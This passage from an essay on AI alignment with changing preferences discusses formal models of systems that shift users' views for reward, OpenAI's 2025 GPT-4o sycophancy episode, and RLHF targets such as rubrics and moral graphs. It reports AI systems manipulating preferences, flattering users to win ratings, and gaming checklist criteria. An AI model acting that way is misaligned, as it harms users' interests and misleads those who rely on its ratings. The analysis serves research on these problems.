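Researchers can also measure persuasion directly by giving some people a bad argument. If it changes as many answers as a good one, the changes are weak evidence that anyone found a better reason. Nielsen and Rehbeck used reversed rules as the bad argument, and the good rules did better than the reversed ones in the laboratory but not online. A developer could similarly show some annotators a sound reason to prefer the warning and others an irrelevant reason, such as that the warning uses shorter words, written at the same length and with the same confidence. If both groups switched to B equally often, the developer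 would have no grounds for treating the new labels as better.

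## Which version of a changing preference a system should serve

The annotator who switched from the warm answer to the warning did so after an hour's thought, and no AI system had tried to persuade her. But when someone talks to an assistant every day, its answers can change what they want, and therefore how they rate its later answers. Even a developer who could track every such change would have to decide which of the user's views the assistant should serve.

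### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

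Their version adds the person's state of mind, θ, and gives each state of mind its own reward function, R_θ. The system's action a can change the state of the world s and the state of mind together:

(s_t, θ_t, a_t) → (s_t+1, θ_t+1)

The same action can get different scores depending on which of a person's states of mind we use to judge it. If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the developer can use it. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

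Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available method would learn if applied to the person at a given moment. It therefore includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, and a change in any of these can count as a change in reward. They would rather not count a change of belief alone as a change in reward, but they doubt that current methods can separate the two.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

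In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob believes them at the next step; if it does nothing, he has his original view. Each view gives each action a score.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's view as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system plans three steps ahead and scores each step by the view Bob holds at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step, when he still objects, and then +100 twice, for a total of 100. Doing nothing earns 10 three times, for a total of 30. The system therefore turns Bob into a believer. If it planned only two steps ahead, it would leave him alone, because showing him the theories would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20. Over ten steps, the totals would be 800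 and 100.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial view prevents this. Three rounds of conspiracy theories now score −300, and doing nothing still scores 30. But if Bob was already a believer when the developer learned his preferences, the same rule gives 300 for showing him more and −300 for stopping. If he later lost interest by chance, the system would try to restore it. Fitting a new reward model every few months might not help, because Bob would keep telling the developer that he likes conspiracy theories.

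Serving someone's initial view can also lead them to abandon it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because this still serves his original ambition.

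The first method adds up scores from different states of mind, which only makes sense if the numbers mean the same thing in each. A defender of the method could say that if becoming a believer were so bad, Bob would have given it a score far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

In another of the paper's examples, a person originally gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, he gives them 25 and 20. He prefers being left alone by five points both before and after, yet a system that scores each step by his current view will influence him twice and then stop, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because leaving him alone for all three steps would total only 15. The system overrides a preference he never gave up because influencing him raises the scores he gives to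 both options.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose. The table shows two scores for each objective when it is applied to Bob over three steps, starting from his original view. The first score is for showing him conspiracy theories every time, and the second is for doing nothing.

| Objective | Which view counts | Result for Bob | How it can fail |
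|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one he holds at each step | 100 and 30, so it converts him | Favours changing people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The one he ends up with | 300 and 30, so it converts him | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The one he starts with | −300 and 30, so it leaves him alone | Locks in the starting view, or pushes Derek into poetry |
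| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had at each step without the system | −300 and 30, so it leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but his views must develop as they would have without the system | Conversion is off limits | Rules out welcome influence, such as good teaching |
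| Myopic reward | The current one, looking only one step ahead | −100 and 10 at the first step, so it leaves him alone | Misses later harm, and keeps feeding someone who already believes |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push him away from that view |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | His original view vetoes conversion | Often permits nothing except inaction |

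Final reward is worse than real-time reward here, because a system optimizing it converts Bob even if it plans only one step. Final reward matters for RLHF because annotators judge an answer after reading it. If we treat each word as a step, they judge from the state of mind the answer put them in, which rewards flattery and confident-sounding mistakes. If we treat the whole answer as one step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues present these comparisons as rough.

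Planning only one step ahead rules out influence that takes longer or is rewarded only later, but it also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, increases clicks at first but later reduces people's trust in the recommendations, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer planning periods. A system can also plan further ahead than it appears to. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system leads it to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

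ParetoUD is their own proposal. It accepts a policy π only if

average total R_θ under π ≥ average total R_θ under inaction, for every θ

and then chooses one that can't be improved for one view without making it worse for another. Each time the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, his original view loses 110 points compared with inaction, so only inaction passes. But the rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would regard staying stuck as the worst outcome whichever she became. The system may therefore encourage her towards either career.

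Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. A digital personal trainer can leave her alone, which she scores at +10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores the nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would approve of the nudge, though others would find it paternalistic. No objective that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently.

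A richer description might include whatever distinguishes the cases, such as whether the system misled anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that developers could identify and collect all the relevant information. Their examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this model. They think ParetoUD would usually recommend inaction, and that any system people use for long will influence them anyway, so they ask what limits that influence should have. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and divides the preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also distinguishes what the system does from how the screen presents it, since designers control the screen.

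The system tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

- Inner coherence: it may not cause too much conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as between what she wants tonight and what she values.
- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline system.
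- Epistemic integrity: on average, it may not increase the factual errors that her preferences depend on.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For bounded influence, let Δ_t be the distance at step t between her expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. The rule is

Σ Δ_t ≤ B and every Δ_t ≤ δ

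where B limits the total change and δ limits the change at any one step.

Requiring reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because by the end he believes the theories and approves of the change. Requiring epistemic integrity would protect him, provided the theories are false and someone can establish that. It would also let the trainer nudge Diana, as long as the trainer told her nothing untrue. Separating beliefs from preferences therefore distinguishes two cases that look identical in the original model.

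It doesn't help when influence involves no factual error. An assistant could accustom a user to constant praise without telling her anything false, and only bounded influence would clearly apply. Whether it stopped the assistant would depend on B, δ and the baseline, all of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. For education, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. They concede that comparing the system with no intervention is a poor test when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They describe their formalism as a sketch and haven't tested it.

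### An update that users liked

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. In what it called an early assessment, it said that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

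User reactions also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. It went with the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' reactions look good.

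In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, OpenAI decided not to privilege users' immediate reactions. It judged the update by its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. That was probably the right decision here, but the company overrode the judgment of the users who had tried the update.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people come to regret flattery, as many shoppers in the RLHS experiment regretted their purchases, but it will help less if months of flattery change what they want. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a change of view is permanent. They prove that if a system can earn a higher average real-time reward after changing the person than it ever could without doing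 so, its best policy over a long enough period is to change them.

The episode is good evidence that people's immediate ratings can favour answers that are bad for them. It doesn't show that a deployed assistant has done to its users what the system did to Bob, because OpenAI didn't report whether the update changed what anyone wanted, and most users had it for only a few days.

### What a better-informed person would want

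Under privileged reward, someone must choose which version of a person's preference counts. Many philosophers would choose an idealised preference, which is what the person would prefer if they were fully informed and had thought carefully.

In 1959 Richard Brandt described an ideal judge as someone "fully informed and vividly imaginative", impartial and calm. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing a person's own desires by whether they would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories would probably fail this test if he learned how people had invented them. Diana's wish to be left alone might fail too, if she vividly imagined how she would feel after exercising. Brandt's test can therefore favour the original view in one case and the later view in the other, although the numbers are the same.

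Peter Railton revised this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual, less informed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. In the business plan example, a fully informed user would already know about the losses and wouldn't need a warning, but she would want her actual self to get one.

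John Rawls described a method rather than an ideal judge. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed going back and forth between judgments about particular cases and general principles, adjusting either until they fit. He called the result reflective equilibrium. Rawls applied the method to justice, but an annotator could use it too. She might start with the principle that encouragement is kind, notice that it conflicts with her judgment about the business plan, and limit the principle to cases where encouragement won't cost anyone their savings.

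Carroll and colleagues doubt that a developer could use idealised preferences as a target. Nobody can put a person into the ideal state of mind and ask her what she prefers. Roderick Firth, who developed the idea of an ideal observer in 1952, thought such an observer would have to be omniscient. The developer can't infer idealised preferences from ordinary choices alone either, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors. Bad chess moves, for example, could come from a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose.

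These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could learn a person's complete idealised preferences, but they are weaker objections to correcting one known error at a time. Once an annotator has seen that the plan's costs exceed its revenue, a developer can find out which answer she prefers, even though she isn't omniscient.

### The missing rational agent

Another objection is that there may be nothing definite to learn. Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain the errors the shell causes, but they assume that the agent inside is rational.

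In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students how much a coffee mug was worth to them. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug first and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Holding the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

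Workers who chose a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of day seems irrelevant to what they should eat a week later. But we can't tell whether they really prefer an apple or a Mars bar just by correcting for it. If people have no underlying rational preferences, removing the influence of hunger may leave them with no preference between the two.

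Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy companies may sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can rank these options by price without knowing anything about the customers' psychology. Missing the losses in the business plan would be a mistake of this kind, but choosing a warmer tone might not be.

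Hausman replied that we can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. He imagined a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets each one afterwards. He argued that from these attitudes, all of which she actually has, we can conclude that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and his co-authors acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised, but they still thought his example made sense only if we assume an inner rational agent.

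We could avoid that assumption by defining purified preferences as the ones a person would have if her attitudes were consistent with each other. This makes no claim about what goes on in her head. But the definition often allows more than one answer, since a student could consistently value the mug at either price. Hausman's example works because the woman's knowledge, her regret and her concern for her health all favour the fruit. I think he is right about cases like hers and Infante and colleagues are right about the mug.

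### When reflection can end in several places

Careful thought may also lead the same person to different conclusions, depending on where she starts. Suppose our annotator first reads about a founder who lost his savings after friends praised his plan. She decides that honesty comes first and interprets later cases in that light. If she had first read about someone who abandoned a good business after harsh comments, she might have decided that criticism needs a great deal of tact. Either way, she could end up with informed, consistent views that she is happy to keep, but the two sets would favour different answers.

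Rawls's method lets a person settle a conflict between a principle and a judgment by changing either one. People in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment settled conflicts in both ways, but they were different people facing different conflicts, so the experiment doesn't show that any one person could have settled the same conflict either way.

A defender of idealised preferences could say that the two versions of the annotator would agree if both knew everything, but nobody can test this. People learn facts in some order, and the first vivid story may affect how much weight they give the next.

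A more useful reply is to rely only on conclusions that every careful route would reach. Both versions of the annotator would want the user to hear about the losses and would differ only over tone. A system could then always mention the losses and let users choose how blunt it should be. Like ParetoUD, this approach lets any one view block a conclusion, so it will offer little guidance where views differ widely.

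We could also accept that several conclusions are reasonable and let the person reach one herself. That respects her independence, but if she thinks the question through with an assistant, the assistant will help decide which stories she hears first.

### Choosing for a later self

Some conflicts between views remain even if everyone is well informed. Derek may know that he will hate being a poet and still want to become one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared two theories of what such a person has reason to do. Under the present-aim theory, Derek should follow the aims he has now, while under the self-interest theory he should do what will be best for him over his whole life. Carroll and colleagues liken the present-aim theory to initial reward. They find it harder to match the self-interest theory to an objective, because "best over his whole life" doesn't specify which version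 of Derek should judge what is best.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving each self a weight and averaging their evaluations. Here is a simple version for Bob, where w is the weight of the believer's view and 1 − w is the weight of his original view. Over three steps,

showing conspiracy theories = −300(1 − w) + 300w = 600w − 300

doing nothing = 30(1 − w) − 300w = 30 − 330w

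The system will convert him if w is above about 0.35. A developer who considers the believer's view illegitimate can set w lower, and one who approves of Diana's trainer can give her later view more weight. But the averaging doesn't provide those weights, so the developer must first solve the original problem of deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's proposal is a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. If the system sets new weights at every decision, it may start plans and then abandon them. And Bob's original scores may already include his opinion of becoming a happy believer, in which case it is unclear what the separate weights add.

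Pettigrew has also discussed when an institution may nudge people towards a choice. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew pointed out that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing people's judgment, and suggested that they should agree both before and after the nudge. The nudge that turned Bob into a believer passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. Diana's nudge also fails Pettigrew's test, since she didn't want it while she was tired.

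Diana could avoid this problem by telling the trainer, on a day when she has plenty of energy, to ignore her protests when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar request. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If she explains that her doctor has lifted the restriction, the Alice who gave the first instruction would probably agree to the change. If she is only hungry, the assistant has to disobey either the earlier Alice or the present one.

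## What a model should learn from a comparison

Even a developer who has decided which of Alice's instructions to honour must still choose what the model should learn from people's judgments. The usual target is a score that predicts which answer people will pick. Developers could instead give later or steadier judgments more weight in the score, try to learn the reasons behind people's choices, or train the model to meet the standards of a role, such as a good adviser.

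### A score that predicts choices

A predictive score can be fitted using only pairs of answers and their labels. If the business-plan annotator picks the warm answer A at ten o'clock and the warning B at eleven, fitting both labels brings the scores of A and B closer together and slightly shifts the scores of similar answers.

This target is best defended as an approximation of whatever the annotators were responding to, for the kinds of answers they saw. The Bradley-Terry model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want developers to stop treating preferences as the goal, but even they accept single scores for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another. Their examples include weighing quality against cost when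 buying groceries and correctness against length in mathematics homework. A correct solution is usually better than a wrong one however much someone values brevity, so few people would have reason to revise their choice.

A defender can also treat revisions as further data. Suppose 60 of 100 quick labels favour A, which puts A ahead by 0.41. The developer then collects 300 labels from people who have thought about the savings at stake, and 70% of them favour B. A model fitted to all 400 labels puts B ahead by 0.51. The score now reflects the change of view, though the later labels alone would put B ahead by 0.85. But this works only if the developer keeps paying for careful judgments.

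A more basic objection is that a label doesn't show what decided the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model has to infer which qualities mattered, and how much, from patterns across similar pairs. If someone prefers B to A, and B is more accurate, shorter and cooler in tone, any of those differences could explain the label.

In the study of legal documents, the better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 pairs and had some of the lawyers judge them. They estimate that about two-thirds of the original comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as a weaker one. This association isn't necessarily a bias, because a thorough legal document may have to be long. But a score fitted to the original labels couldn't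 separate thoroughness from length, and a language model trained on that score could raise it by padding its documents.

### Later or steadier judgments

If people's views change over time, a developer can give old labels less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this by adding one factor to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = − Σ γ^(T − t − 1) ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

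Here t is the time step at which the annotator gave the label, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a label from the latest step counts in full, one from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much, and one from 99 steps earlier counts less than 1%. The same weights work for direct preference optimisation. The developer needs a date for every label.

Son and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the pairs up to a certain step, and another with different preferences labelled the rest. When the switch came at step 81, about a fifth of the labels reflected the new preferences, but a γ of 0.95 gives those labels about 65% of the total weight. Ordinary direct preference optimisation mostly learned the old preferences. Across this and a similar experiment, the weighted version was up to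 20% more accurate when the switch came late and the old and new preferences conflicted on most pairs. When they conflicted on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

Another experiment simulated changing preferences by moving step by step from typical American survey answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. Adding the time step to the request made little difference.

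The preference changes in these experiments didn't come from people changing their minds. The researchers knew when the changes happened and, in one set of experiments, used that date to choose γ. A developer with real labels wouldn't know the date. The exact value of γ may not matter much, since a wide range of values worked in a small simulation.

The method does little for the business-plan annotator. If her two labels are one step apart and γ is 0.95, B is ahead by only 0.05. B would be favoured three to one only if her first label were about 21 steps older than her second. The discount also applies to everything else she labelled at ten o'clock, including poems she doesn't want to reconsider. And if she picked B at eleven because she was tired, B gets the same advantage. Weighting by date therefore suits changes that affect many people at once, such as a new law or a shift in what people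 find offensive. For a single revision that someone has explained, deleting the first label would be simpler.

Steadiness is harder to measure because the developer has to repeat some comparisons. Giving steady answers extra weight could also favour the wrong people. The steadiest participants in the kidney study relied on few features of the patients, so this weighting would give more influence to people who considered less. It would also penalise the business-plan annotator for contradicting herself.

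### Written criteria

Instead of guessing why people chose an answer, a developer can write the reasons down as a rubric. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a simple formula for a rubric-based score:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ measures how well the answer meets one criterion, usually as judged by an AI, and each w is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the annotator starts with a weight of 3 for encouragement and 1 for warning about losses. If A only encourages and B only warns, A scores 3 and B scores 1. After an hour's thought she swaps the weights, so A scores 1 and B scores 3. The new weights also apply to answers about every other loss-making plan, without any new labels. She could add an exception for users who already know about the losses.

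Recent studies disagree about whether criteria predict people's choices better than a single score does. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are easy to misjudge, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Three ordinary scoring models picked the better answer 47% to 50% of the time. AI judges did much better with criteria, but only if people had written them.

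| AI judge | No criteria | Criteria the judge wrote | Criteria people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The low scores in the first column partly reflect how the researchers chose the pairs. The difference between the last two columns is more informative, because those columns differ only in who wrote the criteria. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. Under the criteria written by people, the answer had to ask for the rate. The criteria written by a model checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% scored better. Having models write more sets of criteria barely helped. The best models of late 2026 are newer than these judges and may write better criteria.

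*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports a smaller gain for Yuanbao, a Chinese search service. A model compared 2,000 pairs of sets of search results, and a rubric raised its agreement with people from 68.7% to 79.3%. Weighting all the criteria equally lowered agreement by only 0.3 percentage points, while removing the criteria that described faults lowered it by 6.5. In this case, listing an answer's possible faults mattered much more than choosing how to weight the criteria.

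Criteria can also make predictions worse. In *CriterAlign* (2026), an AI judge without criteria correctly predicted people's choices between pieces of code 60.4% of the time. When a judge scored each piece separately against a list of criteria, accuracy fell to about 50%. When it applied each criterion to both pieces together, accuracy rose to 61.8%, and further changes, including removing unreliable criteria, raised it to 66.3%.

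This may help explain why rubrics did so badly in the legal study, where lawyers also scored one document at a time. When Yang and colleagues checked individual criteria, documents of different quality received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Length probably matters too. Someone who simply favoured length would do well in the legal study, where the longer document was usually better, but badly on Zhang and colleagues' pairs, where many of the longer answers were worse. Criteria therefore seem most useful when appearances mislead, people who understand the task write them, and the judge applies them to both answers at once.

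A language model trained on criteria may find ways to meet them without giving a good answer. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models sometimes described the response they were supposed to write instead of writing it. The method favours objective requirements that each cover one thing, which suits "mentions the losses" but not "is tactful enough that the user keeps reading".

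People may also give reasons that didn't influence their choice, as some participants did when they defended an answer they had rejected. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) offers a compromise by fitting the criteria and their weights to people's comparisons. The model shows how much each criterion contributed to its verdict, so an annotator could review the list and object. Unless she does, the criteria would explain the choices she now rejects as well as they explain her other past choices.

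### Values that people judge wiser

A rubric can contain an annotator's new weights, but it doesn't show that she changed them or why. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes recording such changes in a moral graph, a network of values with arrows that point from one value to another that people consider wiser in a particular context.

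One definition of a value, borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is a criterion that people use when they choose and that matters to them as more than a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to in answering the request, and turned the interview into a "values card" that they could edit.

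GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether that person had become wiser, and Klingefjord and colleagues added an arrow to the graph if a majority agreed. They count a value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against something else that matters.

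The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first developed for ranking web pages. If one person thinks value D is wiser than A, and another thinks A is wiser than B, the second judgment also counts in favour of D, which it would not in an ordinary vote.

The trial involved 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89% thought their own value's position in it was fair.

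Among people who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgments came in, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the process can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. The result is interesting but concerns only one value, which came up in 22% of 60 conversations.

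For the business plan, one card might say to look for what the founder has done well. Another might say to look for facts the founder would want to know before investing, and for kind ways to state them. The graph could have an arrow from the first card to the second in the context "when someone may risk their savings", but no arrow when the founder already knows about the losses. The model could then learn the annotator's change of mind.

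The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. To measure this effect, researchers could show some participants the same change in reverse, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites of sensible rules. A majority might also be persuaded by a story about a harsh critic who learns to encourage people. Participants also judged a fictional person's change of mind, which may be easier to approve of than a change in their own.

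The researchers also tested whether values carry over to new situations. Participants approved of values from other requests about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). But the researchers had selected the values closest to the one each person had already given, which made approval more likely.

Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a finished model on the graph. They suggested looking up the highest-ranked value for each moment of a conversation and having people or an AI rate answers by how well they follow it. Nobody knew whether users would prefer the resulting model. The method also cannot resolve conflicts that no wiser value can settle.

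### The norms of a role

All the targets so far start from what people choose or value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model should learn the standards that suit its job. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms, so a preference isn't the most basic thing to aim for.
2. A single score can represent those preferences only where people are willing to trade all the relevant values against each other. Even then, a score learned in one context may not fit the next.
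3. Preferences change. If someone learns new facts, an assistant can try to serve her better-informed preference. But if she takes up a new way of life, neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed.
4. The preferences alone therefore can't settle which of them an assistant should serve, so it needs some other standard.
5. For a system with a particular job, the standard should be the norms of that job. For a general assistant, it should be the ideal of a good assistant.

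They describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It respects the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might refuse to help the user harm someone.

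Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Developers ask annotators whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful, truthful or harmless. The business-plan annotator has no plan of her own and no savings at stake, so her labels make more sense as judgments about what a good adviser would say than as reports of what she would like to hear. If a good adviser mentions losses that could ruin a client, her first label was a mistake, however much she enjoyed the praise. That standard probably wouldn't determine how warm the warning should be, so the assistant could follow the user's taste on that.

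The data for this target are judgments of whether answers meet a standard, and someone has to set that standard first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate it, because adding up preferences can give the wrong result. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. A majority vote would allow this, but the copyright holders may have a reasonable claim to a veto.

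One objection is that the ideal is too vague to train on. Two people could agree that an adviser should be honest and supportive and still disagree about whether A or B is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive account of a good assistant and that society will have to decide. They suggest training assistants on human judgments of ideal assistance, using methods such as RLHF and the moral graph. The developer would then still rely on judgments that people may revise. The proposal still improves the question, because an annotator asked "Which answer would a good adviser give?" knows what to think about if she reconsiders.

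The fourth step is also open to challenge, because people have preferences about their own preferences, and these can supply the missing standard. When Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, she said which of her wishes should take priority. A defender of preferences could add that the norms of a good assistant matter only because people, on reflection, want assistants to follow them. This reply works less well when someone's higher-order preferences change too, as Bob's did when he became glad to believe in conspiracy theories.

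A single job can also have several sets of norms. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for patients, while physicians may concentrate on accurate diagnosis and treatment. She also warns that helping to set norms is a burden. Groups with the time and institutions to do it would have more influence, so the process could add to existing inequalities.

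### What the developer asked the annotator to do

Whichever target a developer chooses, how much a revised answer should count also depends on why the developer asked for the judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

Annotators may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", which introduced InstructGPT, says that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Under this arrangement, designers who disagree with a label can simply overrule it.

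Annotators may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In its early work, Anthropic mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping that a varied crowd would judge well. Designers have a reason to consider such evidence even when they disagree with it.

Finally, annotators may have authority, meaning their decision counts because of who they are. A single annotator wouldn't have it, but Coyne thinks a random or representative group could act as a "mini-legislature" if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Agreement among its members is then a poor test of quality, because we should expect a representative group to disagree.

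Coyne doesn't discuss people who change their answers, but the roles have different implications for them.

| Role of the annotator | When the second answer should replace the first |
|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | When it is closer to what the designers would say |
| Evidence about a fact | When it rests on better information or more careful checking |
| Evidence about a community's view | When other people in the community would make the same change |
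| Authority | When the annotator says so, under rules that apply to every member of the group |

If the annotator is extending the designers' judgment, having a good reason to change her label doesn't always make the new label more useful to them. Suppose the designers want an encouraging assistant and have considered the risk to savings. Her switch to B then makes her label less useful to them, although her reason for switching might persuade them to change their own minds.

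If the question is whether the plan loses money, and the annotator switches to B after checking the figures, the developer should discard the first label. If she has only looked again and changed her mind, the developer has little reason to prefer either answer. Keeping both is reasonable, but they shouldn't count as two independent judgments.

The annotator's first answer can be better evidence about a community than her revised one. After an hour's thought, she may no longer be typical of people who read such comments quickly, so her first answer may be a better guide to how most users will react. To learn what the community would think on reflection, the developer would have to give other people an hour to think too.

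If an annotator's choice counts because she has the authority to decide, she doesn't have to show that her reason for changing it is a good one, just as voters don't have to justify a change of mind. But the procedure has to be fair. A developer who invites only those who picked A to reconsider could change the result without altering any labels directly, and might then claim that the public had decided. Coyne warns about a similar problem, in which companies appear to hand responsibility to annotators while keeping most of the control.

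The annotator may not know whether her role is to judge for herself or for others. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's request for helpful, truthful and harmless answers could refer to company policy, community standards or the annotator's own view. If she answers first for herself and later for the company, neither answer corrects the other.

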